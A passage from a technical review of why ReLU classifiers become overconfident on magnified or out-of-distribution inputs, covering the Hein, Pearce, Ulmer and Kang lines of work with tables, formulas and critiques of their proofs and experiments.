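Even if all rows differ, two classes i and j can tie at an input x, which happens when (v_i − v_j)·x = 0. The inputs that satisfy this equation form a flat set with one dimension fewer than the input space, such as a line through the origin in the plane. A network has finitely many regions and pairs of classes, so there are finitely many such sets, and together they have zero volume. The theorem therefore holds for "almost every" x in the sense that an x drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of producing an exact tie.

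Near-ties are more common, and resolving them takes a larger α, because the necessary α is inversely proportional to m. Confidence also stays low close to any decision boundary that runs out to infinity. In a final region, the inputs on which two logits differ by less than some fixed amount form a strip of constant width along the boundary. A larger circle around the origin crosses strips of the same width, so the share of directions with low confidence shrinks toward zero as the radius grows.

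### How much scaling trained networks need

Hein and colleagues tested the prediction on four image classifiers. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and residual networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They generated 10,000 images of uniform noise, in which each pixel is a random number between 0 and 1. For each image, they searched for the smallest scaling factor α ≥ 1 that gave a confidence of 99.9%.

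| Training set | Test error | Median α | Share of pixels above 1 at that α |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.51% | 1.5 | 33% |
| SVHN | 3.53% | 28.1 | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.87% | 8.1 | 88% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.97% | 9.9 | 90% |

The last column follows from the factor, since a uniform random pixel multiplied by α exceeds 1 with probability 1 − 1/α. Valid pixels cannot exceed 1, so for all four networks the typical scaled image is invalid. But the factors are small, given that the theorem only covers the limit as α goes to infinity, and Hein and colleagues report that scaling always produced the high confidence.

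The test does not establish that the rays had reached their final regions, because confidence can rise, fall and rise again along a ray and the search stopped at the first α that reached 99.9%. The noise images also cover a limited range of directions because all their pixels are positive. Two such images typically form an angle of about 41°, whereas two vectors with random positive and negative entries would be nearly perpendicular. The medians are for uniform noise and could be quite different for other inputs.

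Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) scaled real images as well as noise in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*. They built two-class problems from the pair of classes that was hardest for a network to tell apart, then scaled up the test images. Networks with ordinary training became overconfident on these images too once the scaling factor was large enough.

### Why temperature scaling and rejection do not help

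Dividing all logits by a temperature T turns V into V/T and a into a/T. If the rows of V are different, so are the rows of V/T, and the theorem applies to the rescaled network just as before. Only the necessary factor changes, to

$$\alpha \ge \frac{A + T\ln\frac{K-1}{\varepsilon}}{m}.$$

With T = 1,000, the input in the three-class example must be scaled by about 38,000 instead of 68 to guarantee 99.9% confidence. But the same temperature also lowers the confidence on ordinary inputs, so a threshold that accepts them must be lower too. With two classes, dividing by T cannot change how any two inputs rank by confidence, so it cannot improve the AUROC. Hein and colleagues add that ODIN is especially unsuited to these cases because its first step moves the input toward higher confidence.

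Kristiadi and colleagues tested temperature scaling. They chose the temperature that best fitted a set of held-out ordinary images, then used confidence to distinguish ordinary test images from uniform noise images multiplied by 2,000.

| Training set | Confidence on test images | Confidence on scaled noise | AUROC | AUROC with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 100.0% | 0.1% | 6.8% |
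| SVHN | 98.5% | 98.7% | 11.9% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.1% | 98.7% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.2% | 99.5% | 2.8% | 2.6% |

An AUROC near zero means the noise nearly always gets higher confidence than a real image. Temperature scaling hardly changes this. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the average confidence on noise is still slightly below 99% even when the noise is scaled up by a factor of 2,000, perhaps because some noise images lie in directions where the top two logits grow at nearly the same rate.

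A reject option lets a classifier decline to answer, typically when its confidence is below a threshold. By the theorem, for any threshold below 1 and almost every x, the confidence at αx exceeds the threshold once α is large enough. A threshold of exactly 1 would reject ordinary inputs too.

Hein and colleagues conclude more generally that techniques that operate on the classifier's output cannot identify these inputs as outliers. This is right for the softmax probabilities, because an easy ordinary image also gets a probability of almost 1 for one class. But it is too strong for the logits. In the three-class example, the top logit at α = 1,000 is 496, so a rule that flags abnormally large logits would catch the input. A check for pixel values above 1 would also catch it.

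Their second conclusion is that only a change of architecture can solve the problem. The theorem holds for every setting of the weights that satisfies the condition on rows, so no choice of training data, loss function or penalty removes the limit as long as the logits remain piecewise affine. Their own training method, which rewards low confidence on noise, does not remove it either. They do not blame the softmax, which is the correct way to turn logits into probabilities for cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Hein told CVPR Daily, a newspaper for the 2019 conference where he presented the work, that the next step was a modified network that provably gives equal probabilities far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding an extra class that dominates the original ones far from the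 data.

### Scaling a single feature

Many classifiers work with tables instead of images. A hospital might predict complications from a patient's age, blood pressure and laboratory values, and an unusual patient might have only one extreme value. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) adapts the argument to this situation by multiplying one feature x_d by α and leaving the others unchanged.

The scaled input now moves along a line parallel to one of the coordinate axes, which usually does not pass through the origin. The lemma still holds, because no straight line can return to a convex region after leaving it. In the final region, the logit of class c changes at the rate v_{cd}x_d, where v_{cd} is the entry of V for that class and feature. If x_d is positive, the class with the largest entry wins, and if x_d is negative, the class with the smallest. (A feature with the value zero stays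 at zero.)

Ulmer and Cinà assume that V has no zero entries in the final region, so every logit steadily rises or falls with every feature. If no two classes have the same entry for feature d either, they prove that the probability of one class tends to 1 as that feature becomes more extreme. A single extreme measurement is then enough to make the classifier almost certain, even if the other measurements are ordinary.

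### Ensembles and dropout

A common remedy for overconfidence is to combine predictions from several networks. An ensemble does this with networks trained separately on the same task. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from a single network by running it repeatedly, each time with a different random selection of units switched off. In both cases the user averages the predicted probabilities and can also measure how much the predictions differ.

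Ulmer and Cinà studied four scores. Besides the confidence of the averaged prediction, they considered the class variance, which is how much the networks' probabilities for a class vary, averaged over the classes, and the predictive entropy, which is the entropy of the averaged probabilities. The fourth score, mutual information, is approximately

$$I \approx H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} H\left(p^{(j)}\right),$$

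where H is the entropy, p⁽ʲ⁾ holds the probabilities from network j, p̄ is their average, and M is the number of networks. It is high when each network is sure of its answer but the answers differ, so it is supposed to isolate epistemic uncertainty.

Their Theorem 1 states that all four scores converge to fixed values as one feature grows without limit, provided that V has no zero entries in the final region of any of the networks. This is plausible because each network's logits eventually change at constant rates. Its probabilities therefore approach limits, and so do the four scores, which are continuous functions of those probabilities. This argument works without the assumption about zero entries.

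Ulmer and Cinà use a different argument to try to prove a stronger result, that small changes to any feature eventually stop affecting the scores. Their assumption is not quite enough to prove this. For example, the logits x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ + x₂ have no zero weights, but magnifying x₂ raises both equally and leaves their gap at x₁. A change to x₁ therefore still affects the probabilities, however large x₂ becomes. Adding the condition that no two classes have the same weight for the magnified feature excludes this case.

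A fixed score need not be overconfident. Suppose an ensemble has five networks and two classes, and each network's confidence tends to 1 as the feature grows. If all five predict the same class, the average confidence also tends to 1, while the class variance, entropy and mutual information tend to 0, so the outlier goes undetected. If three predict one class and two predict the other, the average confidence tends to 0.6, the class variance to 0.24, and the entropy and mutual information both to 0.67, so most thresholds would flag the input.

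Whether an ensemble detects outliers far from the data depends on how much its members disagree there, which the theorem does not determine. Ulmer and Cinà conclude that models meeting their conditions cannot reliably detect outliers, but say the link between the fixed score and the diversity of the networks remains to be explored. Kristiadi and colleagues prove a more favourable result for two classes. Under a standard approximation, averaging over a Gaussian distribution of weights keeps the confidence below a limit that is less than 1 and depends on the spread of the weights.

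### A test on two half-moons

Ulmer and Cinà illustrated their theorem with a synthetic data set of two interlocking crescents in the plane, one for each class. They trained on 500 points, held out 250 for validation, and chose each model's settings from 200 trial runs. The single network had three hidden layers of 25 units. They then mapped each uncertainty score, and how fast it changed, over an area much larger than the crescents.

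The single network's predictions were certain over vast open-ended areas. A band of uncertainty followed the decision boundary and continued beyond the data. Inside the band, moving the input slightly still changed the score. This fits the theory, since a point moving parallel to an axis eventually leaves the band unless the boundary is parallel to that axis. About 6.3% of the points plotted for the single network violated the assumption about zero entries, all in one region in a corner of the plot.

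Most of the combined models also had large areas of constant uncertainty. With Monte Carlo dropout, mutual information was lowest around the training data, as it should be, but the low values continued in a tube into areas without data. An ordinary ensemble reduced this effect, and an anchored ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ, removed almost all of it. These maps support the view that the outcome depends on disagreement between the networks. However, they come from a problem with two features and two classes, so they don't show how much ensemble members would disagree about a magnified photograph or an extreme patient record.

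Ulmer and Cinà leave open the cases of categorical inputs and GELU networks. Their argument does not apply to categories such as blood group, which cannot be scaled towards infinity. Their results do extend to GELU for the confidence of a single network without normalisation layers. Replacing ReLU with GELU changes each logit by only a bounded amount, so as x is scaled up, the gap between the top two logits still grows without limit for almost every x.

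### From the limit to real inputs

The theorem gives no upper bound on β, the factor at which a ray enters its final region. The number of possible on-off patterns doubles with every hidden unit, so the ray could cross a huge number of regions first. In the noise experiments, however, confidence reached 99.9% at typical factors between 1.5 and 28.1. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) discusses the theorem for networks whose inputs include a brain scan and a time. It reports that, on synthetic and real data, predictions reached their limit for distant times only a few years after the observed time points. The limit can therefore affect predictions over periods that doctors care about.

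Images are different because pixel values have a maximum, so a photograph with even one fully white pixel cannot be scaled up without leaving the valid range. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore does not apply directly to images, although they also tested magnified noise clipped back to valid pixel values. Pearce and colleagues argue that magnified inputs are the wrong model of an outlier for high-dimensional data in general.

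The theorem also doesn't apply to an outlier at its original size, where α is 1. The networks that became certain about magnified noise were usually less confident about unfamiliar images than about familiar ones. Hein and colleagues report that their normally trained digit classifier averaged 99% confidence on digits, 82% on handwritten letters, 65% on pictures of clothing and 49% on grey versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Confidence distinguished these outliers from digits with an AUROC between 88% and 99.6%. Their CIFAR-10 network averaged 95% confidence on its own test images and between 74% and 80% on four other image collections, with an AUROC of 85% to 87%.

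Individual outliers could still get very high confidence. The digit classifier gave one grey photograph 99.6% confidence, although it looked nothing like a digit. Hein and colleagues also produced such cases deliberately, by starting from noise images and searching for the change of at most 0.3 per pixel that raised confidence the most. All four normally trained networks had an average confidence of 100% on the resulting images and an AUROC below 4%, although the images still did not visibly resemble the training data. Overconfident inputs therefore exist close to ordinary noise, without the large scaling factors in the theorem, but producing them this consistently took a targeted search.

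## The case that magnified inputs mislead us about high-dimensional data

On standard tests, plain confidence detects outliers much better than chance. Pearce and colleagues attribute this to two side effects of ordinary training that tend to give outliers low confidence. Training spreads the classes evenly in feature space, and it produces layers that discard whatever doesn't help tell the classes apart. They argue that researchers have missed this by reasoning from two-dimensional pictures, where there is nothing to discard and magnifying an input is the most obvious way to make an outlier.

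### What changes between two dimensions and many

A typical picture shows three clusters of training points in a plane, with confidence close to 1 almost everywhere far from them. Pearce and colleagues trained such a network and agree that it is overconfident far from the training data, but they attribute this to the simplicity of the example. With only two coordinates, there are no features to extract, so the last hidden layer holds a trivial transformation of the input. Many of the distant points are also training points multiplied by a large factor α. For a network with features ψ(x), this gives ψ(αx) ≈ αψ(x), and the larger features raise confidence, as Hein and colleagues proved.

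Geometry supports part of this. In a plane, a random direction falls within 30° of a given training point one time in six. In 784 dimensions, the size of an MNIST image, the chance is below one in 10²⁰⁰. An outlier from another source is therefore very unlikely to be a magnified copy of a training image. But the theorem covers almost every direction, including those that resemble no training example. What protects a network from it is that real inputs are not large enough, and for this Pearce and colleagues rely on a different observation, that images, text and audio have bounded ranges. (Patient records often have no such ceiling.)

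For images, the bound is tight. If pixels lie between 0 and 1, an all-white image is the longest possible vector, and it is only √3, or about 1.7, times as long as a typical image of uniform noise. The colour-image networks that Hein and colleagues tested became 99.9% confident on noise only at median scaling factors of 8.1 to 28.1, so no valid image is as long as a typical noise image magnified that much. Their digit network needed a median factor of only 1.5, so length alone does not rule out overconfidence on valid images. A dark photograph can also be scaled up further than typical noise. If its brightest pixel is 0.2, it can be made five times brighter and still be valid.

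Part of the dispute is over what "far from the training data" means. Hein and colleagues apply the phrase to αx when α is large, while Pearce and colleagues use "far" for unfamiliar images with valid pixel values, and add that anyone can check the pixel range. They also ask whether a digit with magnified pixel intensity should count as an outlier. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish covariate shifts, which leave the correct label unchanged, from semantic shifts, which introduce classes the network has never seen. An over-bright 7 is a covariate shift, so a classifier that confidently calls it a 7 is right, even though the image does not come from the training distribution. This reasoning does not apply to magnified noise, which has no correct label, or to a magnified digit whose predicted class changes, which can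 happen in a network with biases.

The approximation ψ(αx) ≈ αz ignores those biases, which at moderate α can make confidence fall before it rises, as in the two-unit network described earlier. This error does not weaken the case of Pearce and colleagues, because they use the approximation to describe the danger they consider unimportant. If anything, the approximation overstates the harm of modest magnification.

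### Confidence as a matter of length and angle

The argument about ordinary-sized outliers starts in the last layer. Let w_i be the output weights of class i, and θ_i the angle between w_i and the features z. Without output biases, the logit of class i is ‖w_i‖‖z‖cos θ_i, and its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne i} \exp\left[-\|z\|\left(\|w_i\|\cos\theta_i - \|w_j\|\cos\theta_j\right)\right]}.$$

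A smaller feature norm ‖z‖ shrinks all the logits by the same factor, so it lowers confidence however the weight vectors are arranged, unless all the logits are equal.

The effect of the angles depends on how the weight vectors are arranged. Pearce and colleagues give an example with the weight vectors (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0), where the first class is sandwiched between the other two. The feature vector (1, 0) points along the third weight vector and gets a confidence of 0.665. Turning it to (0.9, −0.44) barely changes its length and reduces its largest cosine with a weight vector from 1 to 0.9. Confidence still rises to 0.700, because the feature vector has also turned away from the sandwiched class.

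Even spacing prevents this in the plane. Three evenly spaced vectors of equal length are 120° apart, and four point to the corners of a tetrahedron. In general, K evenly spaced unit vectors sum to zero. The squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)cos θ, where θ is the angle between any two of them, so

$$\cos\theta = -\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

For ten classes this is −0.11, which corresponds to an angle slightly more than 90°. The arrangement requires at least K − 1 features, which most image classifiers have.

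Pearce and colleagues prove that this structure minimises the training loss, assuming that each class is a Gaussian cluster, all cluster centres are the same distance from the origin, and large weights are penalised. The loss falls when the features of a class have a high cosine with their own weight vector and low cosines with the others. Since the classes can't all point in opposite directions, the best compromise is to space them evenly. The clusters should also be tight and centred on their weight vectors, and the biases should be zero.

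The table shows what this implies for ten classes with weight vectors of length 1, if the nine classes below the top one all have the same cosine.

| Features | Norm | Largest cosine | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical training input | 10 | 1 | 0.9999 |
| Shorter | 6 | 1 | 0.989 |
| Pointing elsewhere | 10 | 0.5 | 0.966 |
| Shorter and pointing elsewhere | 6 | 0.5 | 0.757 |
| The previous row, magnified fourfold | 24 | 0.5 | above 0.9999 |

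An outlier with weak features in an unfamiliar direction gets much lower confidence than the training input. If its features are scaled up until their norm exceeds 20, it gets higher confidence than the training input, even though their direction hasn't changed. The formula is consistent with both sides of the dispute, who disagree about which rows describe real outliers.

Pearce and colleagues condense the account into one expression, in which m is the largest cosine:

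$$\frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\exp\left[-\|z\|\left(\frac{1}{K-1} + m\right)\right]}.$$

They interpret ‖z‖ as the strength of the distinguishing features and m as the familiarity of their combination. To derive their expression, they set all the other cosines to −1/(K − 1). With evenly spaced weights the cosines must sum to zero, so this is exactly true only when m is 1. The table uses the consistent value, −m/(K − 1), though the difference is small for ten classes. They call their assumptions strong and offer the expression as a mental model.

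A more serious gap is in the claim that confidence is always lower when the largest cosine between the features and a weight vector is smaller. Take three evenly spaced classes and a feature norm of 10. Features halfway between two weight vectors have cosines 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and a confidence of 0.5. Features that lie mostly outside the plane of the weight vectors can have cosines 0.4, −0.2 and −0.2, and their confidence is 0.995. The proof for three classes covers turning features within the plane and lifting them straight out of it, both of which lower confidence, but it does not cover comparisons between two arbitrary feature vectors. An outlier in an unfamiliar direction can therefore get high confidence if the small component it shares with the training data points toward one class.

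### Do trained networks have this structure?

Pearce and colleagues compared the structure with that of trained networks and judged the match reasonable, though imperfect. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) provide stronger evidence in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained 480 networks across three architectures and seven image datasets, continuing well past the point of zero training error. The features of each class shrank towards a single point. The weight vectors approached equal length, the cosine between each pair approached −1/(K − 1), and the vectors lined up with the class averages. They named this neural collapse.

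A class's average features line up with its weight vector only after subtracting the average over all classes. ReLU features are never negative, so the average features of two classes can't be more than 90° apart, whereas their weight vectors are. The mismatch is small when there are many classes. If each of ten classes activated only its own features, with equal strength across classes, the cosine between a class's average before subtraction and its weight vector would be about 0.95 instead of 1.

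The pattern also depends on how the network was trained. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), which studies the pattern in language models, lists noise-free labels and training past zero error among the requirements for it. Papyan and colleagues also used the same number of examples for every class. A network trained briefly on ambiguous or unbalanced data may have a less regular structure.

Pearce and colleagues argue that the ideal structure leaves the most room for outliers. They define the valid OOD region as the part of feature space where confidence is lower than for nearly all training data. With two classes, this region is a slab between two planes parallel to the decision boundary, and tighter clusters allow a wider slab. But a wider slab helps only if outliers fall inside it. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that CenterLoss, a penalty that pulls the features of each class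 towards their centre, makes outlier detection worse. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites earlier work in which nearly collapsed features made outliers harder to separate. A network that maps varied training images to similar features may also map images it has never seen close to those features.

According to both papers, scaling every feature vector to the same length appears to help, even though *Don't Collapse Your Features* also says that it makes collapse happen earlier. So collapse itself may not cause the damage. Neither result refutes the geometric argument, which is about where confidence is low and doesn't establish where outliers fall.

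### What the layers filter out

Pearce and colleagues use a filtering effect to explain where outliers fall in feature space. A classifier of shirts, trousers and bags has units that respond to sleeves, legs and handles, because these distinguish the classes. A handwritten 4 contains few of these features, so it activates the units weakly or in unusual combinations. Weak activation reduces the feature norm, and an unusual combination reduces the largest cosine. In the evenly spaced structure, both changes usually reduce confidence.

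They expected deeper networks to filter more, because units in later layers respond to larger parts of the image and so to more complete shapes. To test this, they trained convolutional networks of different depths on either MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and used the other set as outliers. Accuracy soon stopped improving with depth, but the AUROC kept rising. This matches their expectation, although extra layers also change other things, such as the number of weights.

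They also searched for confident outliers by brute force. They shrank MNIST digits to 9 × 9 pixels, made every pixel black or white, and trained a convolutional network on these images. There are 2⁸¹ such images, about 2.4 × 10²⁴. They drew 2²⁷ of them at random (about 134 million, which they round to 100 million) and looked at the five that the network most confidently assigned to each digit. All of these were noisy but contained recognisable traces of the digit.

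This is good evidence that the network responds to digit-like features across a vast number of inputs, but weaker evidence about outliers in general. Close to half the pixels in a random image are almost always white, so the sample contains practically no blank images, simple shapes or tiny pictures of shoes. The test also excludes magnified inputs by design, because a black-and-white image multiplied by 2 is no longer black and white. Finally, ranking noise images does not show how the network's confidence on them compares with its confidence on real digits.

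*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes NeCo, a detector based on the finding that outlier features are nearly perpendicular to the subspace that the training features occupy. NeCo measures the share of a feature vector's length that lies within that subspace, which is smaller for outliers. If the output weights also lie in the subspace, the perpendicular part of the features adds nothing to the logits, so a small share means small cosines between the features and the weights. This fits the part of the filtering account that concerns direction. The other part, that outliers have smaller feature norms, has to be tested separately.

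Filtering can also hurt detection, because a network that ignores everything except familiar features will miss an outlier that combines them with something new. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) attributes anomaly detectors' consistent misses to new features that the network's representation does not capture. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) trace part of this lost information to small learned weights, which help tell known classes apart but suppress information that would distinguish known classes from unknown ones. Detection improved when they used the features from both before and after this suppression.

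### Why confidence still misses outliers

Pearce and colleagues consider several reasons why confidence falls short of a perfect AUROC. One is saturation, where the computer rounds the confidence of many inputs to exactly 1 and can no longer rank them. Another is extrapolation, where an outlier's features land beyond the training clusters, in a region where softmax is even more confident than on the training data. The features of magnified inputs land in this region. Pearce and colleagues group the harm done by ambiguous classes with extrapolation. The remaining reason is feature overlap, where an outlier and a training input land in the same place in feature space, so no score computed from the features alone can separate them.

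An outlier's features can easily overlap with those of a training class. When Pearce and colleagues included ankle boots among three clothing classes, the network consistently mapped handwritten digits to the boots' features and classified them with high confidence. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers, on airplanes, cats and trucks, and used dogs as outliers. The dogs' features covered almost the same area as the cats' because training did not require the network to distinguish them.

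To measure how much each cause contributes, Pearce and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on each of five image sets, used the other four as outliers, and compared three scores. The first was the entropy of the softmax probabilities. The second was the same entropy after multiplying the logits by 0.1, and they attributed any improvement to saturation. The third was low density under a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the training features. They attributed any improvement of the density score over the softmax to extrapolation and ambiguous classes together, and any remaining shortfall to feature overlap.

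| Training set | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, density | Points lost to extrapolation and ambiguity | Points lost to feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 99.5% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7% | 98.5% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9% | 93.2% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 89.3% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 82.5% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4% | 92.6% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

The published table gives 0.7 for CIFAR-10, which must be a misprint for 10.7, since 100 − 89.3 is 10.7 and the mean of 7.4 is correct only with that value. The caption also gives saturation as the dominant cause of failure in standard training, but the saturation column contains only zeros. The text gives feature overlap as the cause, which is consistent with the numbers.

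On average, then, feature overlap does more harm than extrapolation and ambiguity combined. But on the two sets of simple grey images, extrapolation and ambiguity do at least six times as much harm as overlap. Overlap does more harm on the three sets of colour photographs, and CIFAR-100 alone contributes almost half of the total.

Pearce and colleagues repeated the exercise with EfficientNetB1, a convolutional network pretrained on the large photograph collection ImageNet and then fine-tuned on smaller sets. Extrapolation and ambiguity lowered the score by 0.2 points and overlap by 0.0. They conclude that training on more varied images largely removes overlap. But the datasets and the activation function also changed. The five new sets contained satellite images, tissue samples, pets, flowers and beans, which are much easier to tell apart than CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and plain confidence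 already scored 99.0%. EfficientNet also uses SiLU instead of ReLU.

### How far to trust the attribution

The method assumes that the Gaussian mixture estimates the density of training features well. Pearce and colleagues tuned it extensively, choosing the settings that gave the best AUROC. The 7.4 points are still an upper limit on the effect of overlap, because a better score based on the same features may exist. If one reached 96%, for example, overlap would account for 4 points and the softmax for 7.6, making the softmax the larger cause.

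Even a perfect estimate of the training data's density would not give an ideal outlier detector. An ideal detector uses the ratio of an input's likelihood among outliers to its likelihood among ordinary inputs, and the training density gives only the second of these. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single feature that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for ordinary inputs and on 2 for outliers. Scoring by the exact density of ordinary inputs gives an AUROC of 85.5%, because it also flags ordinary inputs far below 0. Scoring by the ratio gives 92.1%. The method of Pearce and colleagues would attribute 14.5 points of lost AUROC to overlap here, but overlap accounts for only 7.9.

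The same problem appears in real networks. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian mixture to a ResNet-50's ImageNet features, then made the fit progressively worse by replacing each class's measured spread with a uniform one, and outlier detection improved at every step.

They also measured overlap more directly, by training a linear classifier to separate the features of ordinary inputs from those of outliers. A real detector could not do this, since it would need the outliers in advance, but the result shows how much information the features contain for telling the two apart. Much of the error was avoidable. They tested the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far features are from the nearest class centre relative to the spread of the data. Restricting it to the directions most useful for a particular outlier set raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average.

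However, even a very large vision model trained on internet-scale data still lost over 5 points to indistinguishable features when the outliers were photographs similar to ImageNet's, though a more flexible classifier than a linear one might have recovered part of that. Li and colleagues' results support the claim that feature overlap is a major cause of failure and that larger training sets reduce it, but cast doubt on the exact split between 4.2 and 7.4.

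All the outliers in the test were ordinary images with valid pixel values, which matters more to the dispute over magnification than the split does. The test shows that using confidence to detect outliers misses many such images for reasons unrelated to magnified pixels. It can't show how a network would treat magnified inputs if they did occur.

### Inputs outside the argument's scope

Pearce and colleagues limit their claim to outliers from an arbitrarily chosen, unrelated dataset. They exclude adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to raise confidence, such as the noise images that Hein and colleagues optimised. They also make no claim about regression or about calibration, which is how closely a classifier's probabilities match how often it is right.

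Pearce and colleagues also assume that the training classes overlap little. In *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning*, Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani (2024) interpret their work as showing that softmax does reasonably well under these conditions. They contrast this with a study in which softmax entropy took arbitrary values on outliers after the model was trained on many ambiguous digits. Pearce and colleagues report that softmax still reached an AUROC of 84% in that study, against about 94% in their own test with ordinary digits. They accept that ambiguity weakens the signal and suggest using the classifier's accuracy to check for it, since high accuracy means little ambiguity.

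Even under favourable conditions, the signal can be weak. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models trained on ImageNet, using several scores based on the logits, including plain confidence. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, over 60% of the outliers passed on average. With a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, more than 90% of the examples from two other sentence collections passed. One of these poses the same task with the same labels, so high confidence may be justified there. The other pairs questions with possible answers, a task the model's labels were not designed for, and its inputs were ordinary text, which can't be magnified.

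## Whether real outliers produce larger or smaller features

If a classifier's layers filter out everything except familiar features, outliers should produce small features and low-confidence predictions. Kang and colleagues tested a broader version of this idea that also covers regression. They propose that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions tend towards the optimal constant solution, which is the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input.

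### Drift towards a constant prediction

For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the best constant prediction is the class frequencies in the training set. With ten equally common classes, this gives each class a probability of 0.1, the lowest confidence possible, but it can be confident when some classes are more common than others. If 95% of the patients in a training set are healthy, a network that drifts towards the best constant prediction will call an unfamiliar patient healthy with 95% confidence.

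Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted versions of the data. They corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, blurred portraits, and replaced ImageNet photographs with sketches and artistic renditions. They also tested the networks on household objects in new visual styles, living and non-living things from subclasses missing from training, skin lesions of patients from other countries, and Amazon reviews by different users. They used convolutional networks for the images and DistilBERT, a small transformer, for the reviews. Some networks learned to classify with cross-entropy, others to predict rewards with squared error, and others to predict a number along with its uncertainty.

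Kang and colleagues measured the degree of shift by training a simple model to tell the training inputs from the shifted ones. The shift score is the average probability that this model gives to the right answer on the shifted inputs. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the model always separates them with certainty. They acknowledge that the score can be misleading, because a subset of the training data that shares some conspicuous feature would score high even though the network would handle it well.

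For classifiers, they measured the distance from a prediction p to the best constant with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If all K classes are equally common, this distance is

$$\ln K - H(p),$$

where H is the entropy. A prediction that moves towards the best constant is then simply one whose entropy rises.

The average distance fell as the shift score rose for all three types of training. The networks that predicted their own uncertainty predicted more of it on shifted inputs, so the drift is not just all outputs shrinking towards zero. But the trend is in averages over whole datasets, and a detector has to judge individual inputs.

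Two features of the tests limit what we can conclude from them about outlier detection. The shifted inputs mostly still belonged to the training classes, as a sketch of a dog does, so the tests provide little evidence about inputs from entirely new classes. For the Amazon reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only the shifted reviews that the network had misclassified, to amplify the shift. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could bring the average prediction closer to the best constant. The reviews were also the only test on text and the only one with a transformer.

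Kang and colleagues also used the drift to get networks to abstain on unfamiliar inputs. In one task, a network earned 1 point for naming the right class, lost 4 for a wrong one and got 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, always choosing the same class earns an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points, so the best constant prediction favours abstaining. A network trained to predict these rewards did abstain more often as the inputs became less familiar. On four datasets, its lead over an ordinary classifier also grew with the shift. The ordinary classifier could abstain too but almost never did, because abstaining was never the right answer in its training data. The comparison therefore does not show that predicting rewards works better than applying a threshold to an ordinary classifier's confidence.

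### Why the features shrink

A layer's weights amplify some directions in its input strongly and others hardly at all. Kang and colleagues found that the features of training inputs lie mostly in the directions that the next layer amplifies, while the features of shifted inputs lie less in those directions. So the next layer passes on a smaller share of a shifted input's signal. If three successive layers each pass on half the share they would for a training input, the share left at the end is an eighth of the share that would remain for a training input. The biases add the same constants whatever the input, so they make up more of the output as the signal shrinks.

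They checked each step on a small digit classifier given rotated digits and a residual network given noisy CIFAR-10 photographs. In the later layers, the weighted sums shrank as the rotation or noise increased, and a smaller share of the features lay in the directions that the weights amplify most. They then calculated the network's output with the signal into a late layer set to zero, leaving only the biases. This output was close to the best constant prediction.

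The same pattern appeared in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches and renditions, and in small networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or no normalisation. All these checks of the mechanism used convolutional networks, so the evidence for transformers is limited to the drift in DistilBERT's predictions.

### What the theorem establishes

Kang and colleagues support this mechanism with a theorem about bias-free ReLU networks that distinguish two classes. Training is by gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps. The argument has three parts:

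- A network that fits its training data has outputs of at least a certain size on those inputs. The later layers can enlarge features only by a limited factor, so the training inputs must have fairly large features in every layer.
- Gradient descent favours small weights for a given margin. In a sufficiently deep and wide network, this makes each layer respond strongly to almost only one direction.
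- If the outliers' features in any one layer have only a small component along that layer's preferred direction, the network's average output on outliers is small too.

Kang and colleagues hypothesise that real outliers do not align with the preferred direction, because training never optimises the network for outliers. The theorem does not prove this.

The bound they print is also too weak for their conclusion. Up to a constant factor, it limits the average output on outliers to

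$$C_0\left(\varepsilon + c^{1/L}\sqrt{\frac{L+1}{L}}\right),$$

where ε limits the component along the preferred direction, L is the number of layers, and C₀ and c are constants. The second term approaches 1 as L grows, and C₀ is at least 1. Even with ε = 0, the bound therefore allows outputs as large as 1, which is the margin the theorem assumes on the training data. An intermediate line of the proof has a smaller second term that does approach zero with depth, and the conclusion needs that version.

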